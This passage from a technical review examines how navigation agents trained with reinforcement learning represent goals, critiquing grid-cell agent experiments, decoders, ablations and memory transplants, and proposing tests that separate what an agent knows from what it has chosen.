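Those predictions go to the grid network, which learned path integration from labels (see "How do grid-like units arise in trained networks?"). In the full agent, the grid network receives noisy speed signals and is not given the true starting position. Whenever the agent reappears somewhere new, the network has to estimate its position from the vision module's output. In the arena, its average error after 15 seconds was 12 centimetres, compared with 88 centimetres for an untrained network.

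The policy LSTM, the part of the agent that learns from reward, has 256 units, chooses between six actions and estimates value. At every step, it receives the last reward, the last action, features of the current image from a separate image-processing network, and two sets of activities from the grid network's linear layer. The first set, the current grid code, reflects where the agent is now. The second, the goal grid code, is the layer's activity from when the agent last reached the goal.

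The designers built this slot for the goal code into the agent. When the agent reaches the goal, the program copies the linear layer's activity and supplies the copy to the policy LSTM at every step until the next arrival. Before the first arrival, the slot contains zeros. Because the designers fixed what the agent stores, when it stores it and which part of the network receives it, the agent had to learn from reward only how to use the stored code. Experiments with this agent can therefore test whether a network will learn to compare a remembered goal with its present position, but not whether it will learn to remember the goal.

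The term "grid code" is also imprecise, because only 21.4% of the units in the linear layer were grid-like in the arena. The policy LSTM could compare two positions using units that aren't periodic.

The main comparison was with a place-cell agent, whose policy LSTM received place and head-direction activity for the current position and the goal. This activity came directly from the simulator, so it was more accurate than the grid network's estimates. The grid-cell agent still averaged 289 points in the arena, or about 29 arrivals per episode, while the best place-cell agent averaged 238, or about 24 arrivals. In a multi-room maze, the grid-cell agent averaged 347 points, the place-cell agent 259, and an agent with vision and an LSTM but no place, grid or goal code 137.

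Banino and colleagues expected the policy LSTM to perform the vector calculation, but the design doesn't guarantee this. Because training lasted a billion steps and the simulated place cells kept the same centres throughout, the policy LSTM might instead have learned a large table of which way to go for each combination of codes. The best evidence against this comes from a maze with doors. The agents trained in a version 2.7 metres square, then moved to one 4.25 metres long without further training. The grid-cell agent scored 367, compared with 176 for the place-cell agent and 219 for the plain one. A table learned in the small maze should be of little use for codes from positions beyond that maze's edge.

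### Reading distance and direction from the policy LSTM

If the policy LSTM calculates a vector to the goal, its hidden state should contain the distance and the allocentric goal direction. Banino and colleagues recorded the hidden state in 200 episodes for each agent and environment. They focused on the period after the agent first found the goal and reappeared elsewhere, when it might know the goal's location but had not yet learned a route. They gave the agent 8 steps to work out where it was, then sampled the hidden state four times over the next 12 steps.

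They fitted a ridge regression decoder to the later part of each episode, leaving out the first 21 steps after the move, and tested it on the four early samples. For direction, they decoded the sine and cosine and averaged the results. They measured accuracy as the correlation $r$ between predicted and true values. The table shows how much higher the grid-cell agent's accuracy was than the other agents'.

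| Environment and comparison | Gain in $r$, distance | Gain in $r$, goal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, over the place-cell agent | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Multi-room maze, over the place-cell agent | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Multi-room maze, over the plain agent | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the plain agent's accuracy for goal direction was at most 0.34. It was the only one of the three agents that had to remember the goal in its own hidden state. After training on reward alone, that state held little readable goal direction, at least this soon after a move. The comparison doesn't show whether the grid-cell agent's advantage came from its grid network or from its slot for the goal code, because the plain agent had neither.

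Fitting the decoder to later steps and testing it on early ones was a good precaution. Later in a journey, the agent has often turned towards the goal, so a decoder could learn to read the agent's heading instead of the goal direction. Such a decoder would fail just after a move, when heading and goal direction should still be largely unrelated. However, the fitting and test data came from the same episodes, so every goal in the test was also in the fitting data.

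A bigger problem is that a decoder can predict goal direction fairly well from the goal's location alone. If the agent and the goal are each equally likely to be anywhere in a square arena, the goal's east-west coordinate has a correlation of 0.64 with the east-west component of the goal direction, because a goal near the east wall lies east of most places. A decoder that also subtracted the agent's coordinate would reach 0.90. The policy LSTM receives codes for both locations as inputs, so a decoder could get either result even if the LSTM never compared them. The inputs-only and untrained-network controls from the previous section would show what the LSTM adds.

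Distance is harder to predict by accident, since no weighted sum of the agent's and goal's coordinates estimates it well. But the policy LSTM also has to estimate value, which in an open arena depends mainly on the distance to the goal. A single output unit computes this estimate as a weighted sum of the LSTM's activity, so a linear decoder for distance could find much the same weights.

Banino and colleagues also found that episodes with larger decoding errors tended to have less accurate homing over the next few steps, with a correlation of magnitude 0.22 for both distance and direction. Both correlations are printed as positive, but their confidence intervals are entirely negative. A correlation of this size accounts for about 5% of the variation in homing. It could also have a common cause, because an agent that hasn't yet worked out its own position will have a poor goal direction code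 and will also set off badly. Banino and colleagues provide stronger evidence from experiments in which they replaced the goal code or silenced some of its units (see "Does changing these codes change where the agent goes?").

### A city agent that receives its goal as an input

In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) trained agents to move through Google Street View panoramas of London, Paris and New York. The agent sees a 60-degree slice of the current panorama. It can turn left or right by one of two angles, or move to the next panorama, about 10 metres away. When it gets within 100 metres of its goal, it receives a new one, which may be kilometres away.

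The agent doesn't have to remember the goal because a description of it arrives at every step. The description gives the goal's proximity to a fixed set of landmarks. If $d_i$ is the distance in metres from the goal to landmark $i$, the corresponding input is

$$g_i = \frac{e^{-0.002\,d_i}}{\sum_k e^{-0.002\,d_k}}$$

A landmark 500 metres nearer to the goal than another gets $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times the weight. These landmark weights describe where the goal is in the city and don't change as the agent moves. They go to a "goal LSTM", which also receives the image and is trained with labels to predict the agent's heading. A separate policy LSTM chooses the actions. It receives 64 numbers from the goal LSTM but not the goal description itself. The designers hoped this would make the goal LSTM convert the goal's absolute location into a relative direction.

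Mirowski and colleagues fitted a small multilayer decoder to predict the egocentric goal direction from the goal LSTM's 256 units. The average error was about 60 degrees, compared with 90 for random guesses. They conclude that the units carry some information about direction but don't represent space in a coordinate-like way.

Even that may overstate the result, because the goal is usually somewhere ahead of an agent on its way there, so a decoder can get an average error below 90 degrees by always predicting "straight ahead". If the goal were equally likely to be anywhere within 120 degrees of straight ahead, that guess would have an average error of 60 degrees. The result also can't be compared directly with the grid-cell agent's result, which concerns allocentric direction, uses a linear decoder and measures accuracy as a correlation.

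The city agent's behaviour is better evidence that it roughly represents where goals are. Mirowski and colleagues withheld a quarter of the goals during training, in square blocks of different sizes, then tested the agent on them. It missed 11% of the goals in blocks about 250 metres wide, 20% in 500-metre blocks and 38% in one-kilometre blocks, but took a similar time to cover half the distance in all three cases. The agent seems to set off in roughly the right direction for an unfamiliar goal and then fail to find the exact spot, whereas an accurate vector calculation should have worked for the final approach too.

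The goal LSTM's output seems to mean much the same thing in different places. After an agent was trained in four regions of New York, its policy LSTM was frozen and only a new goal LSTM was trained for the Wall Street area. The agent did only slightly worse than one trained there from the start. The output's 64 numbers could encode the direction to the goal, but they could also encode an instruction such as "turn left here", which would transfer between regions just as well.

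### Planning towards a supplied grid pattern

The planning model in REMI works directly with grid codes, but it is not a reinforcement learning agent and uses no reward. Wang and colleagues first trained a recurrent network to do path integration by supervising some of its units to match simulated grid cells in six modules, with spacings starting at 30 centimetres. They then attached a planner that receives the current grid pattern and the true grid pattern of the target location. The planner outputs speed and direction signals, which update the grid pattern as if the animal were moving.

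The planner learned by reducing the difference between the current and target patterns, using pairs of locations at most one second of travel apart. In tests, it planned paths to targets up to 20 seconds away, and the paths were often more direct than the random walks used to choose the targets. A version trained on only 128 fixed pairs of locations could still plan between places 10 seconds apart. It must therefore have learned something about grid patterns in general, as the corridor example would suggest.

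REMI partly explains how an animal might recall a goal. When Wang and colleagues gave the network only the sensory signals from a location, its other units settled into their activity patterns for that location, including the grid pattern. But in the planning tests, the simulator supplied the target's grid pattern, so the planner did not depend on this recall. The planned paths also ignore walls, and the method assumes an environment no larger than about the widest grid spacing. REMI is good evidence that a recurrent network can turn two grid codes into a path, but it doesn't show that an agent trained with reward would do the same.

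### Networks that have to remember the goal

Jin and Jia's maze agent, with its 3 by 3 view, receives no coordinates for the goal. Unless the goal is in the same place in every maze, the agent has to keep some information about it in its GRU from one attempt to the next. Training favoured networks that did this. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm tested 100,000 slightly altered copies of the network on 200 new mazes, ranked the copies by the length of their last successful path, and shifted the network's weights towards those of the best copies.

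The agent could remember the goal's location or merely a route. When Jin and Jia plotted the main components of the 128-unit hidden state, the points often formed a ring. Nearby points on the ring corresponded to similar directions, and distance to the goal sometimes varied between the ring's inner and outer edges. Jin and Jia interpret the pattern as a code for direction and distance.

Their analysis uses the direction of the agent's path, which may differ from the direction to the goal when a wall forces a detour. A ring would also be expected in recordings from any agent that repeats a loop through the maze, because repeating activity traces a closed curve. A better test would be to start the agent from a new position in a familiar maze with its memory intact, because a stored goal location would still give the right direction while a stored route would no longer fit.

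The clearest account of how a network finds the direction to a remembered goal comes from a transformer that Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained on grids of 5 by 5 cells. A transformer processes a list of items, called tokens, in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention can pass information from one token to another. Here, each token except the last describes one move from a random walk through the grid: the starting cell, the action, the next cell and whether there was a reward. The last token, the query, describes the agent's current cell, and the network has to choose an action.

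Each cell appears to the network as ten random numbers, which are similar for neighbouring cells and new in every grid. The goal also changes, so the network has to find it from the rewards in its list of past moves. The full list stays available and doesn't have to fit into a hidden state. During training, the network received the best action for each query instead of learning by trial and error from reward, but it never received a position or an angle.

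In new grids, the trained network often went straight to the goal after a single reward in its list. If the list contained only a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random actions. Linear decoders tested on new grids could read the agent's position and the angle to the goal from the query token by the second of three layers. The cells' numerical labels were new in each grid, so the decoders could not simply have memorized where each label belongs.

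To find out which memories this depends on, Fang and Rajan blocked the query token's attention to selected moves, one layer at a time. Blocking made little difference in the first and third layers. In the second, blocking moves near the agent's current cell or near the goal led to worse choices, but blocking moves in between did not. They infer that the second layer compares the agent's position with the goal's. The result fits that account and is hard to reconcile with a search along the path, because such a search would need the moves in between.

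The decoded angle might still reflect the network's upcoming action more than a direction in space. To choose an action on this grid, the network needs to distinguish only eight cases, because the goal lies either directly along one of the four movement directions or between two of them. But a decoder for the value of the agent's position worked better when Fang and Rajan defined value by straight-line distance than by the number of moves. The best action depends only on the number of moves, so the network seems to have learned more about the geometry than its task required, which makes it less likely that the angle mainly reflects the upcoming action.

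Fang and Rajan also trained the same kind of network on branching mazes of up to 127 cells, where knowing the straight-line direction to the goal doesn't help. At each cell, the agent can go back towards the root of the tree, take the left or right branch, or stay put. In the full maze, the correct action is to go back towards the root in almost every cell, and to take a branch only in the six cells on the path from the root to the goal.

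Here the network instead seems to mark the moves on that path in advance and look up the relevant one when it has to choose, going back towards the root if it finds none. Decoders could classify a stored move as on or off the path. Restricting the last layer's attention to stored moves involving the current cell did not worsen the network's choices, but restricting it further to those off the path did. A network can thus navigate to a remembered goal without calculating its direction.

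## Does changing these codes change where the agent goes?

If the policy LSTM in Banino and colleagues' agent receives the goal code for another location, the agent heads there instead of to the real goal. The evidence that the grid-like units steer the agent is much weaker, and in a related path-integration network, most of the units that track position are not grid-like.

### A goal code from somewhere else

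The policy LSTM receives the goal code as a separate input, so an experimenter can easily replace it. Banino and colleagues took an agent trained in the square arena, froze its weights and ran it in a normal episode. After its sixth arrival at the goal, they replaced the goal code with the grid network's activity from a random point the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that point and circled it, much as a rat circles the empty spot after experimenters remove the platform from a water maze.

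This is the most convincing of their interventions. The grid network itself had produced the substitute pattern, so the policy LSTM received a familiar kind of input, and the change in behaviour must come from the code's content. After six arrivals, the policy LSTM could also have stored the real goal in its own hidden state, but any such memory was too weak to override the new code.

The agent probably circles because the slot normally changes only when the agent reaches a goal, so finding nothing at the new location leaves the code as it was. Training also never gave the agent a badly wrong goal code, so it had no chance to learn when to give up.

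Banino and colleagues illustrate the result with a plotted path. They don't report how many substitutions they tried, how often the agent reached the new location or how close it came. The substitution also replaced the activity of all 256 units, and only about a fifth of them were grid-like. An agent that used a place code instead might well have behaved the same way. The experiment therefore shows that the goal code can steer the agent, but not which of the code's units matter.

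### Training without the goal code

Banino and colleagues also trained a version of the agent that never received the goal code. It averaged 123 points per episode in the arena, compared with 289 for the full agent and 112 for the plain agent. Each arrival earned 10 points, so the current grid code without the goal code added about one arrival per episode.

They call this lesioning the code, but it differs from damaging a trained agent because the new agent had a billion training steps to find another solution. The policy LSTM still received the current grid code and the reward, so on each arrival it could in principle have stored the goal's position in its hidden state. It did not learn to do this well enough to benefit much. The result shows that this design needs the slot to learn the task well. It is weaker evidence about how the full agent uses the slot, since the two agents have different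 weights and may have different strategies.

A more direct test would be to set the slot to zero in a trained agent. The slot contains zeros in every episode until the first arrival, so the agent has been trained on that input. If the agent depends on the code, zeroing the slot should make it go back to exploring.

Other agents received a different kind of code. Two had simulated place cells whose firing fields were the same size as those of the grid-like units, and one of the two also matched the number of fields. They scored 212 and 225 in the arena. A third agent, tested in the multi-room mazes, had the same grid network as the grid-cell agent, but its policy LSTM received the network's place and heading outputs instead of its linear layer's activity. These outputs are calculated from the linear layer, so they can't contain more information about position than the layer does. This agent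 did much worse than the grid-cell agent, so the linear layer seems to provide position in a more useful form. But most units in that layer are not grid-like, so the comparison doesn't show that the grid-like ones are responsible.

### Silencing the most grid-like units

To test the grid-like units specifically, Banino and colleagues silenced part of the goal code. They first trained a separate agent while silencing a random 20% of the goal code's units, choosing a new set every 100 training steps. They then ran the best-performing agent for 100 episodes under each of the conditions below. They did not silence any of the current grid code during training or testing.

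| 64 of the 256 units silenced in the goal code | Average score | Accuracy of distance decoding ($r$) |
|---|---|---|
| The most grid-like | 126.1 | 0.38 |
| Random, sparing strong heading units | 152.5 | 0.45 |
| Random, from 174 units with several patches of activity but no grid pattern | 151.7 | Not reported |

Silencing the grid-like units reduced the agent's arrivals per episode by about 2.6 more than silencing random units did. The third condition makes it less likely that silencing any units with several patches of activity would have had as large an effect. Distance to the goal was also harder to decode from the policy LSTM when the grid-like units were silent. Banino and colleagues write that the codes for the vector to the goal deteriorated, but they give figures only for distance, so the effect on goal direction is unknown.

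The size of the effect is very uncertain. The difference between the first two scores is 0.38 standard deviations, and the published 95% interval for this number is 0.34 to 0.42. That is much narrower than 100 episodes per condition can support. The usual formula for the standard error of an effect size $d$, with $n$ episodes in each condition, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}+\frac{d^2}{4n}}$$

With $d = 0.38$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is 0.14, which gives an interval of about 0.10 to 0.66. The published interval matches the formula's result without its first term. The effect is probably real for this agent, but it could be small or fairly large, and it might differ in another agent trained the same way.

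Banino and colleagues suggest that the effect was mild because the agent had learned to cope with missing units. Any fifth of the code could be missing during training, so the policy LSTM had to rely on many units. This training may therefore hide the importance of particular units. Banino and colleagues expect that without it, silencing units would have caused a catastrophic drop in performance. But that drop would be just as hard to interpret. An agent can fail simply because its input looks unlike anything in training, so every unit may look important.

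Training with incomplete codes also doesn't make the conditions equivalent. If this agent had about as many grid-like units as the main one (around 55), silencing a random 20% of units would have removed about 11 of them at a time. The agent would have had almost no practice working without any of them, as the first condition required. The third condition silenced only 37% of the patchy units, so plenty of similar ones remained. Part of the difference may therefore come from removing a whole class of similar units at once, whatever their activity maps look like. A fairer control would silence an entire group of 64 similar units that are not grid-like.

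There is no score for this agent with its goal code complete. The full agent's 289 points aren't a suitable baseline because that agent trained normally. If the 123 points of the agent without a goal code are a fair estimate of how this agent would score without one, silencing the grid-like units removed nearly all the benefit of the code. But that estimate also comes from agents trained differently.

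Substituting only part of the code would avoid the problem of missing input. An experimenter could give the grid-like units their activity from another location and leave the other units with the code for the real goal. If the grid-like units determine where the agent goes, the agent should head for that other location. It should do so less often when the experimenter changes the same number of patchy units instead.

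Agents trained with all their units intact can depend heavily on a few of them. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) report in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* that masking critical individual units had dramatic effects on the behaviour of agents that navigated to given coordinates or to a type of object. But a large effect from silencing one unit doesn't show that the unit's spatial tuning caused it, because a unit of any type can be critical, as Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's aiming task showed.

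### Which units keep track of position?

The grid-like units in Banino and colleagues' agent are in the linear layer, which receives activity from the grid network's LSTM but sends none back, so they can't be what tracks the agent's position. Silencing them could change the place and heading outputs and what the policy LSTM receives, but path integration in the grid network's LSTM would continue as before.

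In other networks, the grid-like units are in the recurrent layer itself, so experimenters can test whether they help with path integration. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* (2023), Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues tested this in a version of Sorscher and colleagues' network. Although the paper refers to virtual agents, the network has no goal, reward or policy. It receives a starting position and a series of velocities, and learns to output the activity of simulated place cells at each of the next 20 steps. Schøyen and colleagues trained it on three environments that had the same size and shape but differed in where the place cells were centred.

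Grouping the network's 4,096 recurrent units by their activity revealed three groups, 604 units in all, whose combined activity formed a torus, like that of a grid module. Most of these units were active in parallel bands and had no hexagonal pattern. Only 56 were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, compared with about 89 expected by chance.

Schøyen and colleagues then silenced units 10 at a time by setting their incoming weights to zero, and measured the error in the network's position after 20 steps. Silencing units with high grid scores had about the same effect as silencing random units. The error grew much faster when they silenced units from the torus group. Silencing 200 of those broke down the torus and left the network barely able to integrate its path, while silencing 200 random units left the torus intact. Because the two targeted groups were the same size and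 lost units at the same rate, this comparison is fairer than the one between grid-like and patchy units in Banino and colleagues' agent.

When Schøyen and colleagues silenced grid-like units, the error stayed almost constant along the path. Damage to units that track position should cause an error that grows with every step, because mistakes in path integration add up. Schøyen and colleagues suggest that the grid-like units instead help turn the network's internal position into place-cell activity. This fits the pattern-formation account, in which the place-cell targets produce the hexagonal maps.

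Silencing two small groups of mostly border-like units also increased the error considerably, so the torus group isn't the only one that matters. Schøyen and colleagues used the same settings as Sorscher and colleagues, and they acknowledge that such patterns form under only a small range of settings. Still, Nayebi and colleagues had also found that silencing grid-like units did relatively little harm. Xu and colleagues cite recent experiments as a sign that path integration depends more on a coherent torus than on the shape of individual units' maps. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that integrates its path without any grid-like units, though this doesn't rule out a role for grid cells in animals.

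These findings don't contradict the ablation in Banino and colleagues' agent, because units that do little to track position might still help compare it with a stored goal. But the fact that grid-like units appeared when a network learned path integration doesn't show that they do the path integration in a navigation agent.

### Taking shortcuts

Banino and colleagues tested whether their agents would take a direct route when one became available. An agent that has memorised a route should stick to it, while one that has calculated a vector to the goal should prefer an opening in that direction.

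In the linear sunburst maze, a simplified version of a maze Tolman designed for rats, five parallel corridors lie between the start and the goal. Only one door is open until the agent first reaches the goal. All five doors then open, and the agent returns to its starting position and heading. The agents had trained in other mazes where doors opened and closed at random, and their weights were frozen for this test. The grid-cell agent strongly preferred the doors on the most direct routes. It scored 124 points per episode, compared with 61 for the place-cell agent and 60 for the plain agent.

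The place-cell and plain agents had already done badly in the training mazes, averaging 91 and 49 points against the grid-cell agent's 284. A general weakness in mazes with doors could therefore explain their low scores in the sunburst maze, even if they had no particular difficulty with shortcuts. This makes the comparison with the grid-cell agent less informative.

The double E-maze gives a fairer comparison. It has a central room with three corridors on each side, and the goal is at the bottom left or bottom right. During training, the shortest corridor on each side was closed at both ends, so the agent could not enter it or see inside. One of the other two corridors on each side was open, and which one could change each time the agent reached the goal. The grid-cell and place-cell agents did about equally well during training. In the test, all corridors opened after the agent had reached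 the goal once. The grid-cell agent then took the short corridor, while the place-cell agent kept using a longer one.

The grid-cell agent had never been inside that corridor, so it can't have memorised a route through it, but it might still have reached the goal without calculating a vector. The short corridor is also the closest to the central room. Because the open corridor kept changing during training, an agent could have learned to enter the first open doorway on the goal's side, which would lead it into the new corridor. The place-cell agent trained under the same conditions and didn't do this, so the training doesn't always produce such a rule, but the grid-cell agent might still have learned it.

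Behaviour alone can show that an agent isn't limited to routes it has travelled, but not which internal code makes it flexible. Combining behavioural tests with changes to the codes would help identify that code. In the sunburst maze, an experimenter could replace the goal code with one from a location behind a different door. An agent that steers by the goal code should switch doors, but one that always takes the first open doorway should not.

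### Transplanting a memory

Wijmans and colleagues changed an agent's entire memory rather than a chosen code. They let a blind agent travel from a start to a goal in an unfamiliar house, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent at the same start, with the same goal. The second agent averaged 85.0% path efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first and 84% for the best sighted agents they cite.

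The transplanted memory accounts for only about 13 of the 22 points of this improvement. The experimenters gave other second agents either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that they had moved along the first agent's path, and both groups scored about 72%. Part of the rest comes from leaving out the roughly 5% of trips in which the first agent never reached the goal. Those trips count as zero in the first agent's average, which would be about 66% without them. The remaining difference, from 66% to 72%, must have some other source.

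The second agent had the same design, inputs and reward as the first, but had trained with such transplants. The test houses were new to both agents, so any knowledge of a particular house must have come from the transplanted memory. The untrained network's memory gave no benefit, which shows that the first agent had learned to store something useful.

To find out what the second agent did differently, Wijmans and colleagues measured the average distance from each point on the first agent's path to the nearest point on the second agent's path, and the same average from the second path to the first. The first average is larger than the second if the first agent made a detour that the second one skipped. The difference was 0.52 metres with the transplanted memory, 0.21 metres with an empty memory, and 0.23 metres with the untrained network's memory.

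Wijmans and colleagues also report that the second agent travelled through places the first had not visited, for example by cutting across a room where the first agent had followed the walls. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the first agent's, little more than one forward step. They don't give the same measurement for agents with an empty memory, which would also stray from the first agent's path. The average may include a few larger shortcuts, but it is weak evidence that the memory indicates open floor in places the first agent had not visited.

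The memory was equally useful for the return trip from T to S. This makes it less likely that the memory holds only a sequence of actions, because the second agent would have to reverse both the sequence and the turns. In another test, the second agent received only the transplanted memory and its own last action, with no information about its position or heading. The experimenters trained it for this test with an extra reward for turning towards the shortest route, and it could often complete trips of up to 5 metres.

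In all of these tests, the second agent had learned to read the first agent's memory, so its success shows that the information was available, not that the first agent used it. The memory limits described earlier show that the first agent depends on its memory, but they don't show which of the memory's contents it uses.

A simple extension would be to give the final memory back to the first agent, without further training, and send it from S to T again. If it took a shorter route at once, that would show that its own policy can use the record. A failure would be less informative, because the agent's reported position would jump from T to S, which never happens in training and could cause the failure.

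Jin and Jia's maze agent avoids this problem because it normally keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. Jin and Jia changed only the combinations of hidden units that correlated most strongly with the agent's path. Replacing these with the activity that accompanied the corresponding path shortened the agent's routes and increased its success rate. Another intervention caused performance to collapse. They conclude that these combinations drive the agent's decisions. That is plausible, but the combinations might encode the next few moves instead of direction and distance. Testing this would require inserting the activity for a different goal and starting the agent somewhere that requires different moves.

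### What each intervention can establish

Information is available in a network's activity if another system can extract it. A code is sufficient to redirect an agent if changing the code alone changes the agent's destination in the expected way. It is necessary if the agent can't perform as well without it. None of these properties implies the others. For example, if a network has two copies of a goal code, silencing either one may have no effect because the other can replace it. Silencing them one at a time would then suggest that the agent needs neither copy, even though it needs at least one.

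| Intervention | What a clear result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting a code | The code is sufficient to redirect the agent while its other inputs stay the same | Which of the code's units matter |
| Withholding a code during training | This design needs the code to learn the task well | How an agent that has the code uses it |
| Silencing units after training | This agent needs the units, if silencing comparable ones does less harm | What the units encode |
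| Giving a memory to an agent trained to read it | The information is available | Whether the original agent uses it |

A decoder also shows only that information is available in the agent's activity, but experimenters can use what the decoder has learned to edit that activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such edits in an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The researchers trained linear decoders to read the planned movements of the agent and the boxes, then used the decoders' weights to edit the agent's memory at chosen squares of the puzzle. In levels with a shortcut, the edits made the agent form and carry out a worse plan. In other levels, the researchers tested whether edits could make the agent act optimally when it otherwise wouldn't. Researchers have also edited activity in a maze network that pursues the wrong target (see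 "When an agent goes to the wrong place, does it still know where the goal is?").

An experimenter could use the same method on the policy LSTM in Banino and colleagues' agent, with the decoder for goal direction. If an edit that shifts the decoded direction by 40 degrees also turns the agent's path by about 40 degrees, the agent uses the decoded signal. But the agent would turn the same way if that signal were the direction the agent had already chosen to travel, rather than the direction to the goal.

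## Does a readable goal direction show what the agent knows or what it has chosen?

In the published experiments, a readable goal direction could show either what the agent knew or what it had chosen, because the agents knew of a single goal and always pursued it. Here, an agent knows where a goal is if its activity or weights hold information that could guide it there, and it has chosen the goal if it is heading there now. The two differ when an agent knows where a place is but is heading somewhere else. Nobody tested the goal-direction decoders described so far in that situation.

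### Why the labels coincide

The problem follows from four premises:

1. The agent knows of only one goal, because most training tasks reward a single location in each episode.
2. It pursues that goal as soon as it knows of it. It earns nothing elsewhere, and discounting makes any delay costly.
3. In open space, it pursues the goal by moving straight towards it.
4. Fitting a decoder finds whatever activity best predicts the labels, regardless of what that activity does in the network.

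Suppose $g_i$ is the goal direction in recording $i$, and $c_i$ is the direction of the chosen target. By the first two premises, $g_i = c_i$ in every recording. For any predictions $\hat y_i$, then,

$$\sum_i (g_i - \hat y_i)^2 = \sum_i (c_i - \hat y_i)^2$$

An experimenter who wants to decode what the agent knows will therefore end up with the same decoder as one who wants to decode what it has chosen. Collecting more recordings, testing on held-out episodes or comparing with an untrained network won't distinguish the two, because the two labels agree in those cases too.

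The third premise often fails in ordinary recordings, because agents have to turn round and walk around obstacles, and on some of those steps the next movement differs from the goal direction. The first two premises usually hold unless somebody designs the task to break them.

Banino and colleagues fitted their decoder while the agent was often already heading for its goal, so the decoder could have learned to read the agent's heading. Testing it soon after the agent reappeared elsewhere guarded against this, but the decoder could still have been reading the direction the agent had chosen. The agent had nothing to pursue except the goal, and it may already have settled on a direction by the ninth step, when the test began. Decoding errors were linked to poor homing, but that link would also appear if the decoder were reading the agent's choice, since an agent that has chosen the wrong direction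 will go the wrong way.

The other decoders have the same limitation. Mirowski and colleagues' city agent receives one goal at a time and heads for it. Fang and Rajan placed one reward in each grid. Their evidence that the decoded angle is more than the next action bears on the third premise but doesn't affect the first two. The decoders in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* read the goal's location instead of its direction, so their output is less likely to be confused with movement, but the agent is also supposed to be going to that location.

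### A detour and two remembered sites

Suppose the goal is due east of the agent, behind a wall, and the only door is due north. An experimenter has fitted a decoder for goal direction in open space and now applies it while the agent walks to the door. If the decoder outputs east, the network's activity carries the direction of the goal regardless of the route. If it outputs north, it was probably decoding the direction of travel. The two directions are 90 degrees apart, so even an inaccurate decoder can easily distinguish them.

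Separating knowledge from choice takes two sites, because on a detour to a single goal, the place the agent remembers is also the place it means to reach. Suppose the agent has found two sites, A and B, and a signal indicates which one currently gives reward. The experimenter fits a decoder to A's direction using only trials on which the agent pursues A, then tests it on trials on which the agent pursues B, at a spot where A lies east and B lies north. The decoder will output east if it reads a memory of A, or north if it reads the chosen target.

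The agent's next movement is also north in this test, so a wall is useful here too. If the only way out is a door to the west, the three possibilities give three different answers:

| What the decoder for A's direction reads | Pursuing A, open space | Pursuing A, door to the north | Pursuing B, open space | Pursuing B, door to the west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of A | East | East | East | East |
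| Chosen target | East | East | North | North |
| Next movement | East | North | North | West |

For the middle row, we assume that the chosen target is the final destination. If the agent treats the door as a target in itself, we can't use the two columns with doors to distinguish target from movement.

The test is valid only if the agent still remembers A while it pursues B. It may have forgotten A, as the blind agents seem to forget detours. The experimenter should switch the signal to A after each test and count only the trials on which the agent then goes straight to A. The sites must also move between episodes. Xu and Barak's agent had two possible reward locations and a signal to choose between them, but the locations never changed, so its weights could store both.

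Even when two sites are placed independently, their directions from the agent are related, because both are measured from the same position. An agent near the west wall, for example, will probably have both sites to its east. If the agent and both sites are equally likely to be anywhere in a square arena, the east-west displacements to A and to B have a correlation of 0.5. A decoder that reads only the displacement to B can therefore predict the displacement to A better than chance. To show that the agent also encodes the site it is not pursuing, the decoded displacement to that site must correlate with the true one above 0.5, not just above zero.

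### Other ways to pull them apart

In a simulator, the experimenter can save the agent in the middle of a journey, including its hidden state, and resume it twice, once with the signal that site A is rewarded and once with the signal for site B. The two copies start with the same position, heading and past. A memory of where A is should be decoded identically from both, while a code for the chosen target should change soon after the signal does, perhaps before either copy has moved. The signal is an input, so it will alter the activity of any network. But it only identifies the rewarded site as A or B, not where that site is, so it can't by itself explain the result if the decoded direction shifts correctly to the newly rewarded site in each new layout.

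Another approach is to give the agent a reason to postpone its goal. For example, it could be rewarded for entering unvisited areas during the first 200 steps, and for reaching the goal only after that. An agent that came across the goal early would know the goal's location while heading elsewhere. *Latent learning* (2025) describes a related task, modelled on Tolman's experiments with rats. An agent that sees only a 5 by 5 patch of squares has to reach whichever of 20 objects a cue names. In each maze, 15 of the objects serve as targets during training. The agent passes the other five many times but never has to go to them until the final test. The task measures behaviour, but a decoder could also be applied. If it could read the direction to one of those five objects while the object was out of view and the agent was heading to a different one, the agent would hold information about a place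 it had never pursued. Much of that information might be in the weights, since the agent trains repeatedly in the same mazes.

The foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues choose among several remembered food patches. The researchers treated each choice as made 50 steps before the agent ate at the patch, and compared the chosen patch with the others. However, they decoded only the agent's own past and future positions. The same recordings could show whether the direction to a patch is readable when the agent chooses a different one. Agents that pursue a proxy for their intended goal offer another test (see "When an agent goes to the wrong place, does it still know where the goal is?").

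In passive transport, the program moves the agent while its network keeps running. The agent no longer chooses its movements, but the network still outputs an action at every step. The experimenter should record these outputs, because a decoder might read them instead of the goal direction.

Transport can also disturb the memory it is meant to test. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied a policy that steers a simulated aircraft to a destination through moving traffic. Occasionally, an outside controller takes over the steering while the policy's hidden state continues to update. After these interruptions, task variables were harder to decode from the hidden state and collisions were more likely. If a decoder fails during transport, the unfamiliar sequence of inputs may therefore be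 the cause. Conrad and colleagues reduced these effects with networks that process information about the interruption, and the best of these had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions. A transport experiment could likewise include an input that marks when the program is steering.

If new recordings are impossible, regression can control for upcoming movement. For the activity $h_j$ of unit $j$, the experimenter fits

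$$h_j = \alpha_j + \beta_j \cdot g + \gamma_j \cdot m$$

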